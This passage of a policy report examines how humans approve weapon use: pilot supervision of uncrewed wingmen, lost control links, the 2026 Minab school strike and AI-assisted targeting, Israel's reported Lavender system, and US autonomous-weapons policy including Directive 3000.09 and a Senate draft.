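If the enemy shoots down an uncrewed jet, no pilot dies. A Gripen pilot who delays a shot to check the target may have to stay within range of enemy missiles, but an uncrewed wingman can take that risk instead. The pilot can therefore more safely refuse or delay the wingman's shots, which may be the best argument that uncrewed aircraft make human approval easier. This advantage shrinks when the wingman is defending the pilot's own jet, because delay then endangers the pilot.

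### How many wingmen one pilot can supervise

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, doesn't think the service has solved the workload problem. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his remarks at a conference on 1 December. He said the mental load on operators generally was already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything asked of them in real time. He warned that connecting uncrewed aircraft and all their sensors could make this worse by "drowning people in the data".

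The Air Force has not settled how many uncrewed jets a pilot will command. Past proposals range from three to eight for each crewed fighter. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that automation that asked for the operator's consent worked well with up to four simulated aircraft, but their operators sat at a desk and were not also flying a jet.

The more wingmen a pilot supervises, the longer a request to fire can wait. The crew over Serbia took nine seconds to decide once they had a clear picture. Suppose an F-22 pilot also needs nine seconds for each shot, and every wingman asks for approval at the same moment. With three wingmen, the last request waits 18 seconds before the pilot looks at it. With eight, it waits 63 seconds, during which two jets flying at each other at 900 kilometres an hour would close by more than 30 kilometres. Requests won't usually arrive all at once, but they will tend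 to bunch because several aircraft can have targets in the same minute of a fight.

A pilot under that pressure could spend less time on each request or approve several together, and either would let more false cues through. The software could sort the requests and show only the most urgent, as the Longbow radar does, but then the pilot would depend on the software's ranking.

Cropsey proposes making the decision simple. He compares the ideal display to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but easy to use, and says that choosing what to shoot should be "a largely intuitive decision" for the person in the fight. This is plainly right for flying and navigation, but it is risky for approving a shot. The easiest display to use is one that recommends an attack, and in Crocoll and Coury's experiment, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status reports. A simple display could still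 include the few facts that might stop an attack, such as how old the track is, whether a second sensor agrees and whether the aircraft is following an airline route.

Cropsey also wants decisions that are faster and "more lethal", though he tells his team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt". Another safeguard would be to have someone with less to do give the approvals. In the Australian test, the Super Hornet's crew dealt with the target while someone aboard the E-7A authorised the shot. An air force that copied this would need enough of these operators and a working radio link to them.

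### A useful surprise or a fault

A test pilot who supervised early flights of collaborative combat aircraft writes in War on the Rocks that pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour by a machine as a malfunction. But the software in these aircraft is supposed to find solutions that its operator may not have thought of, so its behaviour can be both correct and unexpected. A pilot who stops it whenever it does something surprising loses much of its benefit.

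The pilot's example comes from the first live flight of the common software on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area of the map and choose which way to turn to stay there, which an ordinary autopilot could do easily. When the jet made an inappropriate turn, the pilot ordered it onto a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision. The team also had an expert on call throughout the test, which a pilot in combat won't have.

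An odd turn may be sensible. If one corner of a patrol area closes, for example, the software may cut across instead of following the new edge, because it can cover more ground that way. Existing guidance, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, doesn't teach operators how to judge such unexpected behavior. The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising the software. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the software rather than for a person. It would also state the risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

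Suppose a wingman's software has a fault on 1 task in 100, and the fault always surprises the pilot. Suppose the software also surprises the pilot on 5 percent of the tasks it performs correctly. About one surprise in six then comes from a fault, so the pilot has good reason to step in. If the developers then improve the software's tactics so that it surprises the pilot on 20 percent of the tasks it performs correctly, only about one surprise in 21 comes from a fault. The software has as many faults as before, but a pilot who has learned to expect good surprises is more likely to let a fault pass.

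The test pilot expects software to handle whole missions one day "except for target selection and weapon employment". But an unexpected manoeuvre may be the first sign that the software has misidentified a target. If a wingman suddenly turns towards a distant aircraft, it may have found an unexpectedly good position, or it may have labelled an airliner as a threat.

When the target itself is unexpected, the old habit of suspecting a fault seems better. An operator could treat an unexpected proposal to fire as an error until another source confirms it, but accept an unexpected warning against firing much more readily. The crew of the Vincennes rejected such a warning. This rule would sometimes let an enemy escape, and it would be a poor one for a crew under missile attack.

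### When the link fails

No radio link can guarantee the Air Force's promise that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". An enemy will try to jam the link, and it may also fail on its own. Pietrucha raised this objection to uncrewed fighters in 2015. An uncrewed jet that loses its link has no one aboard to decide whether to attack, unlike a crewed jet that loses touch with headquarters.

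According to the test pilot in War on the Rocks, traditional aircraft that lose contact with their pilot follow a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand. The public accounts of the American shots don't explain what collaborative combat aircraft will do if they lose contact, including whether an approval the operator has already given still stands.

If the link fails before the operator has approved an attack, the rule forbids the wingman to fire. If it fails after launch, the operator can no longer send the missile a cancel command through the jet. The rule is harder to apply when the link fails between approval and launch. Suppose an F-22 pilot has ordered a wingman to attack a particular aircraft, and jamming cuts the link ten seconds later, while the wingman still needs half a minute to get into position.

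A wingman that loses contact with its operator could hold fire. This is the most natural reading of the rule, since an operator who can't reach the aircraft can't command it. It is also the safest choice for any friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. But an enemy who learned of it could use a jammer to stop every wingman in the area from firing. A commander whose plan depended on hundreds of these aircraft would then be under great pressure to relax the rule.

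An uncrewed jet that holds fire after losing its control link would usually also fly home, so that it can be used again. But a silent jet carrying missiles towards a friendly base can look like an attacker. The Tornado's crew died in 2003 while flying back to base, after their IFF had failed. An uncrewed jet would need an IFF that works independently of the control link, and a safe corridor like those the Defense Science Board wanted for crewed aircraft.

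The third choice is to act on the earlier approval. In the half-minute case, this is similar to firing a long-range missile that nobody can recall, which can meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions for control. The pilot chose the target, and the information is only seconds old. The comparison would not hold for an approval that covered a kind of target in a block of sky and was still in force an hour after the last contact.

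An approval to fire becomes less reliable over time because the facts behind it change. Suppose that each minute there is a 2 percent chance of an event that would have made the pilot cancel, such as a friendly jet entering the area. The approval would still be sound 98 percent of the time after one minute, 82 percent after ten and 55 percent after thirty. The true rate might be very low over an empty sea that commanders had closed to other traffic, and far higher near an airline route or along the path of returning aircraft.

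If approval to fire remains valid after the link is lost, it needs an expiry time. Other limits would help, such as requiring the software to keep the same track without a break, stay inside a set area and check again for an IFF reply just before firing. These conditions resemble the start and stop points that an RAF pilot sets for Brimstone. They also make the software do the fail-safe's job, which it can do only for changes that somebody predicted.

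If wingmen hold fire without a link, the enemy can prevent a shot by jamming. Under this third choice, wingmen act on earlier approvals, so jamming instead stops the pilot from cancelling an approval, even after seeing a mistake.

It may be better to transfer control to another human. Trevithick reports that the American services want their operators to be able to pass control of uncrewed aircraft back and forth, and in the Australian test the E-7A's operator took charge of the MQ-28 only after take-off. If jamming cut off the F-22, a radar aircraft on a different link might still reach the wingman. The radar aircraft's operator would have to know what the first pilot had approved and why. It would be safer to cancel the old approval at the handover and have the new operator decide again, but that takes time and the target may get away.

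A short link between two jets is generally harder to jam than a long one, which is a reason to put the operator in a nearby fighter despite the workload. Anduril described the July shot as "beyond-line-of-sight", so the order must have travelled through some kind of relay, which an enemy could also attack.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida in early December 2026 for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command and control. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the aircraft for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live test of the whole chain, alongside several types of crewed fighter. He expected it to build trust, and he wanted to learn whether the radio works and whether "the button I push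 to say 'target'" works properly. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December.

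## Approving strikes at high volume in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school. For targets planned in advance, staff make most of the judgments about context before any aircraft takes off or missile launches, and the crew that fires may never see the target.

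### From a database record to a launch crew

The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes how staff then nominate a site, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Sensitive targets may go to someone more senior. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) also lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and "targeteers", whose job includes checking that a nominated site is a legitimate target, before the launch crew at the end of the chain.

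A building doesn't move, unlike the truck at the edge of the village, so staff can identify it and determine its coordinates years before a strike. But its use can change in that time, and a crew that receives only coordinates won't know.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is used after the first intelligence comes in and before the later reviews. It combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. During the planning for Iran, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Inquirer. It ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that much of this work now took several minutes.

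Maven may have "suggested" targets mostly by sorting sites that people had listed long before. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades.

### What the military said about numbers and AI

On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, gives a Pentagon total of 13,000 targets for the first weeks of the war. None of these figures shows how many separate approvals commanders gave, since one approval might cover several buildings on a base.

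DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Cooper also said in the video that AI tools were cutting work that used to take hours or days to seconds. He did not name the tools, but added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, although targeting doctrine approved that April discusses future systems in which AI acts and humans monitor it.

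These statements may well be accurate. What happened at the school doesn't contradict them, because they cover only who makes the final decision, not what that person can see or how long they have to decide.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the southern town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it on the first morning of the war, about an hour after the bombing began, as parents were arriving to take their children home. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. A letter from some two dozen senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children.

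The missiles appear to have hit where people aimed them. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. A bomb guided only by coordinates could have hit the church in Serbia in the same way.

The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show a wall around it from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were painted blue and pink, and the school had been online for years. The DIA's record still described a military site. Officers at CENTCOM used that outdated record to create the coordinates, people briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026).

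Old satellite imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from around 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed these features and nobody recognised them, perhaps because officials had already accepted the record's description of the building.

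At least one analyst recognised them and noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

The Pentagon's platform for developing targets also included warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes for CNN that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. Two of his sources say this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

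Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the error. Their work includes mapping who lives and works around a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

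Human Rights Watch (2026) holds that the American military clearly failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The UN experts went further and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. In their view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The State Department rejected the experts' report. If CNN's account of the bypassed warnings is right, the finding of recklessness would be much easier to defend, because a commander who overrides a warning can't claim to have had no sign of the risk.

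### What is known about AI's part

Officials who worked on the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the personnel expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

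The original error was human and years old. People had classified the building as military and failed to correct the record. Staff entered that record into Maven with many others, and Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. A paper list could have carried the same mistake. Maven may have added speed, and perhaps made the record look as if it had been checked when it had only been processed.

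The two accounts of the warnings imply different remedies. If staff waited for an alert that Maven never gave, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, and a better alert might have saved the school. If commanders saw warnings and bypassed them, they were overriding the machine, which is hardly automation bias, and another alert would do little. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same headquarters. No public account explains whether the warnings in the targeting platform also appeared in Maven.

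Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already found some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps. That seems promising in this case, because Google Earth had shown the play area since 2017. More software could have helped, but only if someone had been required to act on what it found.

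The public still has no account of who approved the target, what that person saw, or whether Maven's ranking made any difference. The reason for the strike is also uncertain. One of the Post's sources said the record listed the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. The UN experts said the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, a claim the other accounts don't contain.

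An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigation report in April. Cohen writes that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. An official told him that the internal investigation was meant to replace it. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. By 22 November, according to 72news.ru, the Pentagon had still not given the causes. Most of what is known therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or their superiors.

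### How many people a check requires

If each of 1,000 targets got one 20-minute review, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. The 20 minutes is an assumption because the United States has not published its actual review times, but the reported numbers of targets give some idea of the scale.

| Workload | Targets | Minutes per target | Hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
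|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, one reviewer per target | 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 42 |
| Average day up to 11 March | 458 | 20 | 153 | 19 |
| First day, four reviewers per target | 1,000 | 80 | 1,333 | 167 |

The third row is closer to the real process, in which an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeteer and a lawyer might each look at the target. This would take a lot of people, but the American military is large enough that it could supply them.

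The specialists in civilian harm were in a much worse position. If the one remaining member of CENTCOM's team had reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had 29 seconds for each. The old team of ten would have had almost five minutes per target. In practice, specialists would not divide their time equally, because many targets, such as a missile site in the desert, need little of their attention. But someone has to identify those targets, and a school labeled as a military site would probably have been counted among them.

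These rows also assume that staff review targets on the day of the attack, but they had longer to review the first day's targets. The senators say that the administration spent weeks planning the war, and three people could do 333 hours of checking in three working weeks. Volume is therefore a better excuse for mistakes in the second week than for the strike on the school in Minab, which was on the list for the first morning. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that a demand for an overwhelming first blow came in the last days of February and left less time to finalise targets. Hundreds of sites were also added to the list in the weeks before the attack, although it isn't clear whether the school was among them. If staff had only three days, checking every target once would have taken about 14 people.

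The warnings could have reduced the work further. If they had marked a hypothetical 200 of the 1,000 records as out of date, nine people could have spent 20 minutes on each of those 200 in one day. If most of the records were old, the warnings would have saved little time, and it would be easier to understand why commanders ignored them.

Having enough time to review a target helps only if the reviewer also has new information. Suppose 1 percent of the records describe sites that are no longer military. A first day of 1,000 targets would then include ten such mistakes. The careful reviewer from the rocket launcher example would let one through, and the hurried reviewer would let through eight. Over 13,000 targets, the careful reviewer would miss 13 and the hurried reviewer 104. But even with a whole afternoon for each target, a reviewer who compares the record with the old imagery it was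 based on may catch none of the mistakes.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza does include how long an officer spent reviewing each target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man.

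The officers said that the army had examined a sample of several hundred names before it relied on Lavender, and found about 90 percent of them correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch few of these mistakes, because a man whom the software had confused with a militant would pass. As in the rocket launcher example, r would be close to 1, and the approval would hardly change the outcome. Approving 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

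The Israeli military denied this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its orders require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that combines intelligence and gives people a score could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is about the review. Even if a rule requires an independent examination, officers under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on it, so the military's answer doesn't settle what happened in practice. The accounts of six anonymous officers don't establish how every unit worked either. The military has not released the time analysts took or the share of names they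 rejected, which could answer much of the criticism.

In November 2023, the Israeli military said publicly that the aim of its Gospel targeting system was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. The match rate could rise because the software improved or because analysts stopped disagreeing with it, and the rate alone would not show which had happened.

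There is no basis for applying the 20-second figure from Gaza to Iran. Lavender reportedly marked individuals from patterns in data, while the record at Minab described a building that people had classified years earlier. An analyst checking a target in Gaza would have had to work out who a man was, but a recent picture might have been enough to check the building in Minab.

### Control before the trigger

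CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, anticipated much of this. CNA (2018) argued from past American operations that people need to exercise control throughout the targeting process, from planning onwards. It said that human control of the final decision to fire, the focus of diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the time, would not protect civilians well enough.

Part of the argument is that people make mistakes when deciding whether to fire. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, rather than from blasts that reached bystanders near a real target. In Kunar province in 2011, a commander approved an attack on four girls who were cutting grass with sickles on a ridge. Soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week took them for people digging, one with what looked like a weapon on their back.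 The girls weren't wearing headscarves because they were using them to carry the grass.

A second part concerns information that never reaches the person who decides. In Uruzgan province in 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts elsewhere told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground who had to decide never learned this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. Similarly, in CNA's account of the F/A-18 that a Patriot system shot down in 2003, a radar aircraft had identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own track.

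More precise aircraft don't necessarily reduce civilian harm. In Afghanistan, drone strikes led to civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, according to a study that CNA cites. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor exchange of information, and a belief that the drones' precision made careful procedures less necessary. Officials now describe a mistake similar to the last one at CENTCOM, where some staff assumed that Maven would find the problems.

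CNA also offers evidence that preparation before an operation can help reduce civilian casualties. From 2009, NATO's force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and placed snipers so that troops would have less need of bombs and artillery. Soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Because this evidence compares casualties over time, other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall.

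Minab strongly supports the negative half of CNA's argument, because a rule that a human must press the button would have changed nothing. The Navy fires Tomahawks from ships and submarines, and a launch crew with a set of coordinates has no reason to suspect that the target is a school. The organisation had the useful information, but not where it was needed, as with the analysts' warning in Uruzgan.

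The Minab case gives less support to the positive half of the argument. People were already involved at every stage of the process, and they had chances to correct the error in 2019, in the later reviews and when the warnings appeared. When control is spread over many people, each has a reason to think that somebody else has checked. Heller's preference for decisions taken before combat also looks less secure, because the order for a massive first day of strikes made the planning as rushed as combat.

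People still need to look at the target late in a strike, even when they have exercised control early. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear, and the crew over Serbia saved the church in the last three seconds. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can take new instructions by satellite during flight, so someone with a current picture of Minab might in principle have diverted the missiles, but there is no public account of anyone watching.

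The existing warning could be strengthened into a lock. If a site had not been reviewed within a set period, the database would block the target from going forward for approval until an analyst had examined a recent image and signed the record. Commanders would need a way to override the lock for a launcher about to fire. They would have less reason to override it for a building that had been on file for years, when their own government was choosing the date the war would start.

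## American policy and the United Nations talks on the human role

Neither American policy nor any treaty requires a person to approve every shot a weapon fires. The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, and a Senate committee proposed turning much of the directive into law. A United Nations conference in Geneva gave governments two more years to draft international rules.

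### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive's first version, according to his think tank's preface to Scharre (2023). Michael Horowitz, who wrote with Scharre on meaningful human control, oversaw the 2023 revision.

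The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A C-RAM operator has seconds and a planning staff may have weeks, so one fixed level of human judgment wouldn't suit both. But the directive also doesn't specify when people must exercise their judgment, or whether they must judge each target. A commander who chose an area and a pilot who chose a truck could both claim to have met the standard.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The provisions and definitions of the 2023 version also omit the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz told reporters that the revised directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

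Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. A Patriot battery that met this last requirement in April 2003 would have warned the tactical director that an order to make it ready would cause it to fire.

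The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if the machine selects the targets and semi-autonomous if a person does. Under the glossary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial copy, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it, so the category includes weapons with a human on the loop. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and even choose when to fire, provided the operator decides which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack.

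A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't qualify.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before they enter service. One of the under secretaries is different for the second review. A substantial change to the software, mission or intended targets restarts the approval process.

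Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review. So are supervised defences that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, though for bases and crewed vehicles the exemption covers only defence against very fast or very large attacks. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

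It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through them.

The GAO, which examined the Longbow in the 1990s, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects in October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

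Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a nonbinding 2021 memo. But the directive tells weapon developers to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, which will be hard if hardly anyone is available to explain it.

### Four orders to a wingman

The directive's categories depend on what the operator has selected, so the same uncrewed jet can move between them.

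| Order to the wingman | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft | Semi-autonomous | Not if the jet has no autonomous mode |
| Attack this flight of four aircraft | Semi-autonomous | Not if the jet has no autonomous mode |
| Attack any fighter in this block of sky that doesn't answer an IFF challenge | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at my jet while I supervise | Autonomous, with supervision | Probably not |

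A wingman that finds a target and waits for a pilot's approval is semi-autonomous. It can remain semi-autonomous even if its software picks the exact moment to launch, as the YFQ-44A's software apparently did in July 2026.

The pilot in the third row, who approves attacks in an area in advance, has described a class of targets, and the directive doesn't count this as selecting a specific group. It would count if the pilot had seen four enemy fighters on radar and ordered the wingman to attack those four when they entered the area.

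The exemption in the last row might cover crewed enemy fighters as well as missiles. Both are equipment, but a fighter has a person inside, and the directive refers readers to a military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel". If crewed fighters count, a supervised wingman defending its pilot could in some circumstances shoot at them without the weapon having gone through senior review.

The Air Force's promise that its wingmen will not use weapons autonomously is therefore stricter than the directive. If a software update let the jets hunt for targets across an area, the three officials would have to review it. Once they approved the new mode, the Air Force could drop its promise without violating the directive.

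The directive also does not settle what a wingman should do after losing its radio link. The aircraft cannot ask for further input, so it must stop once it is outside the time or area its commander intended. Within those limits, it could act on an approval the pilot had already given. The directive sets no maximum time, so a mission planner would have to decide whether an approval lasts one minute or thirty.

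### The doctrine of April and the memorandum of June

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from the current practice, where "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

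This is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. Other passages in the doctrine warn against relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. The directive would be the obvious place for them, but its central phrase is ambiguous.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews afterwards. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.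 A weapon that a person only supervises could meet that definition, so it fits the doctrine's future systems as well as today's. The memorandum explicitly mentions human oversight only when it accuses competitors of neglecting it.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment over force.

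The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By 5 December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. The Pentagon might have issued a new one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Outside experts disagree about how much should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a broader definition of an autonomous weapon. It notes that people still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the force, although higher-level software may soon choose the targets and assign the weapons. Its definition would therefore cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human action, even if it runs on a headquarters computer.

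This would close a gap, because the directive covers only weapon systems and so presumably exempts the Maven software that recommended the school at Minab as a target. But the new definition would not have made Maven an autonomous weapon, since people approved its targets. It would have helped in that case only if the Pentagon had also extended the semi-autonomous category to targeting software. Maven would then have needed realistic testing and clear displays, but not senior review.

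### "A human is always in the loop"

A Pentagon official responded to Bloomberg's report by saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further, attributing to Directive 3000.09 the position that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

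The first statement can be consistent with the doctrine because it describes the present, while the doctrine describes a possible future, and because the Pentagon can decide which decisions are "critical". The second is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines weapons that attack without further human action and sets out how officials may approve them. Patriot's automatic mode, in which the operator only supervises, is older than the directive.

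The second statement makes sense only if "in the loop" has a looser meaning. Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where to use it. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and former adviser on AI ethics, who says the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop".

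In that sense, however, the statement would be true of every weapon ever made, including the completely autonomous systems in the doctrine, so it could not reassure anyone who wanted to know whether a person approves each target. The doctrine uses the phrase more narrowly, for systems in which a human initiates the action. The Pentagon could clear this up by stating which weapons now in service can fire without a person approving each target, and under what conditions.

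### What the Senate committee would add

Congress could set a standard that the Pentagon can't change by itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorization act, which includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that people must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

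The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, intervene or end its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. No autonomous system could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

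The records and reports may be the most useful additions. In training before 2003, Patriot batteries repeatedly took simulated shots at friendly aircraft, and a shared record of those errors would have been harder to ignore. Selection records could also let investigators compare what the software reported with what the operator approved.

The requirement to supervise would be harder for a wingman to meet. If it means continuous supervision, the jet could not fire after losing its link, even at an aircraft the pilot had approved as a target ten seconds earlier. If it means only that the design must allow supervision when the link works, the draft treats a lost link much as the directive does.

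The proposal urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and would write the existing review process into law. It would also give much of the responsibility for checking systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

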